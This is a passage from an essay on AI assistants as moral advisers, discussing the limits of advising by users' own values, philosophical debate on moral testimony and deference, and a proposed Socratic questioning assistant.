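The rule still needs limits. A woman who hates depending on others may have values that favour an assisted death, but an assistant shouldn't tell her to die. A father who thinks girls need little schooling might ask whether to take his 13-year-old daughter out of school. Advice that followed his values would wrong her, so the assistant has to rely on a widely shared value that he rejects.

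Another problem is that the user may have been taught their values by someone else. Higgins describes a feminist argument that culture limits what women can want, as well as what they can do. If the daughter writes that she would be selfish to keep her job, she may be reporting her family's opinion. An adviser can ask whether she would call her brother selfish for keeping his. But an adviser that dismissed every traditional value as the product of pressure would be replacing her values with its own. If she has thought about it and still believes that she owes her mother care at home, it should advise her on that basis.

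### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Even if an assistant has good grounds for a verdict, some philosophers doubt that a person should simply accept it. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

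Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Eleanor couldn't say whether the same objection applies to eggs or leather. Hills also thinks that if Eleanor gives up meat only on her friend's word, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right.

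Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) distinguishes deferring to someone on a moral question from deferring to them on the relevant facts. If Eleanor's friend knows more about how farmers treat animals, Eleanor can sensibly defer to her about that and change her own moral view as a result. It seems odder for Eleanor to agree with her friend on all the facts and then accept her moral conclusion on trust. In later work, McGrath suggests that part of the problem is checking who the experts are. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but to test a moral adviser, people have to rely on the moral judgment they wanted help with.

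This problem is worse with an assistant, because it may argue well for either side and its maker may have trained it to hold back on some subjects. Its medical or legal knowledge is often a good reason to defer to it on facts, but gives it no special authority on how much an embryo matters.

Other philosophers think these doubts go too far. In 2012, Paulina Sliwa defended moral testimony by pointing out that people often rely on a friend's moral advice without seeming to do anything wrong. Someone who is furious with her sister may know that her judgment is poor, and do better to trust a calmer friend who tells her not to send an angry letter and work out the reasons later.

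Hills's argument is also weaker against advice than against blind trust. If the assistant gives its reasons, as in the answer to Lakshmi, the user can examine them and perhaps understand the problem better than she would have alone. So the argument is mainly a reason not to give verdicts without reasons. It doesn't support a sharp line between private and public questions, because a voter who relies only on ChatGPT's word that euthanasia should be legal lacks understanding, just as Eleanor does.

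Still, deferring to an assistant may be slightly worse in public life. On Rawls's view, citizens who support a law on a fundamental question should be able to justify it with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, and "the assistant told me" is not such a reason. A woman who follows an assistant's advice about her boyfriend doesn't owe her fellow citizens an explanation.

### An adviser that asks questions

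In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant designed to avoid this kind of deference. They reject a system in which designers choose the values, the machine works out the right answer, and users are expected to obey. They also criticize one that takes the user's values as fixed and calculates what to do, because the user would learn little and might never question those values.

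Their assistant would instead talk with the user, supplying relevant facts, asking what she means by her terms, pointing out gaps in her reasoning, and making her aware of her own limitations. It could also help her carry out her decision. If the daughter wrote that she had promised never to put her mother in a home, it might ask what the promise was for, and whether her mother would still hold her to it. The aim is to help people become better at moral reasoning as well as make a better decision this time.

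Socratic questioning answers Hills's worry better than a verdict does, and it can work for policy as well as for private life. But a Socratic adviser isn't necessarily neutral. In Plato's *Crito*, an old friend visits Socrates in prison and offers to help him escape execution. Socrates questions him about justice and obedience to the law until the friend has no arguments left against Socrates staying to die. Few people would call that non-directive. Lara and Deckers would also have their assistant test whether a judgment is ethically plausible, which brings back some of the designers' values because someone has to decide what counts as plausible.

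One could reply that a user can challenge a question more easily than a ruling, and that a system with no moral standards would help a bigot apply his prejudices more consistently. Both points are fair. An assistant could make its questions easier to challenge by explaining why it asks them. For example, it could tell a user that it is asking about her brother because she may be doing more than her share.

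Answering questions also takes time and energy that some users don't have. Someone who needs to decide by Friday may want one good question and then an opinion. Asking the woman whose husband times her shopping more questions about what she means by "controlling" could do the same harm as advising her to see his side.
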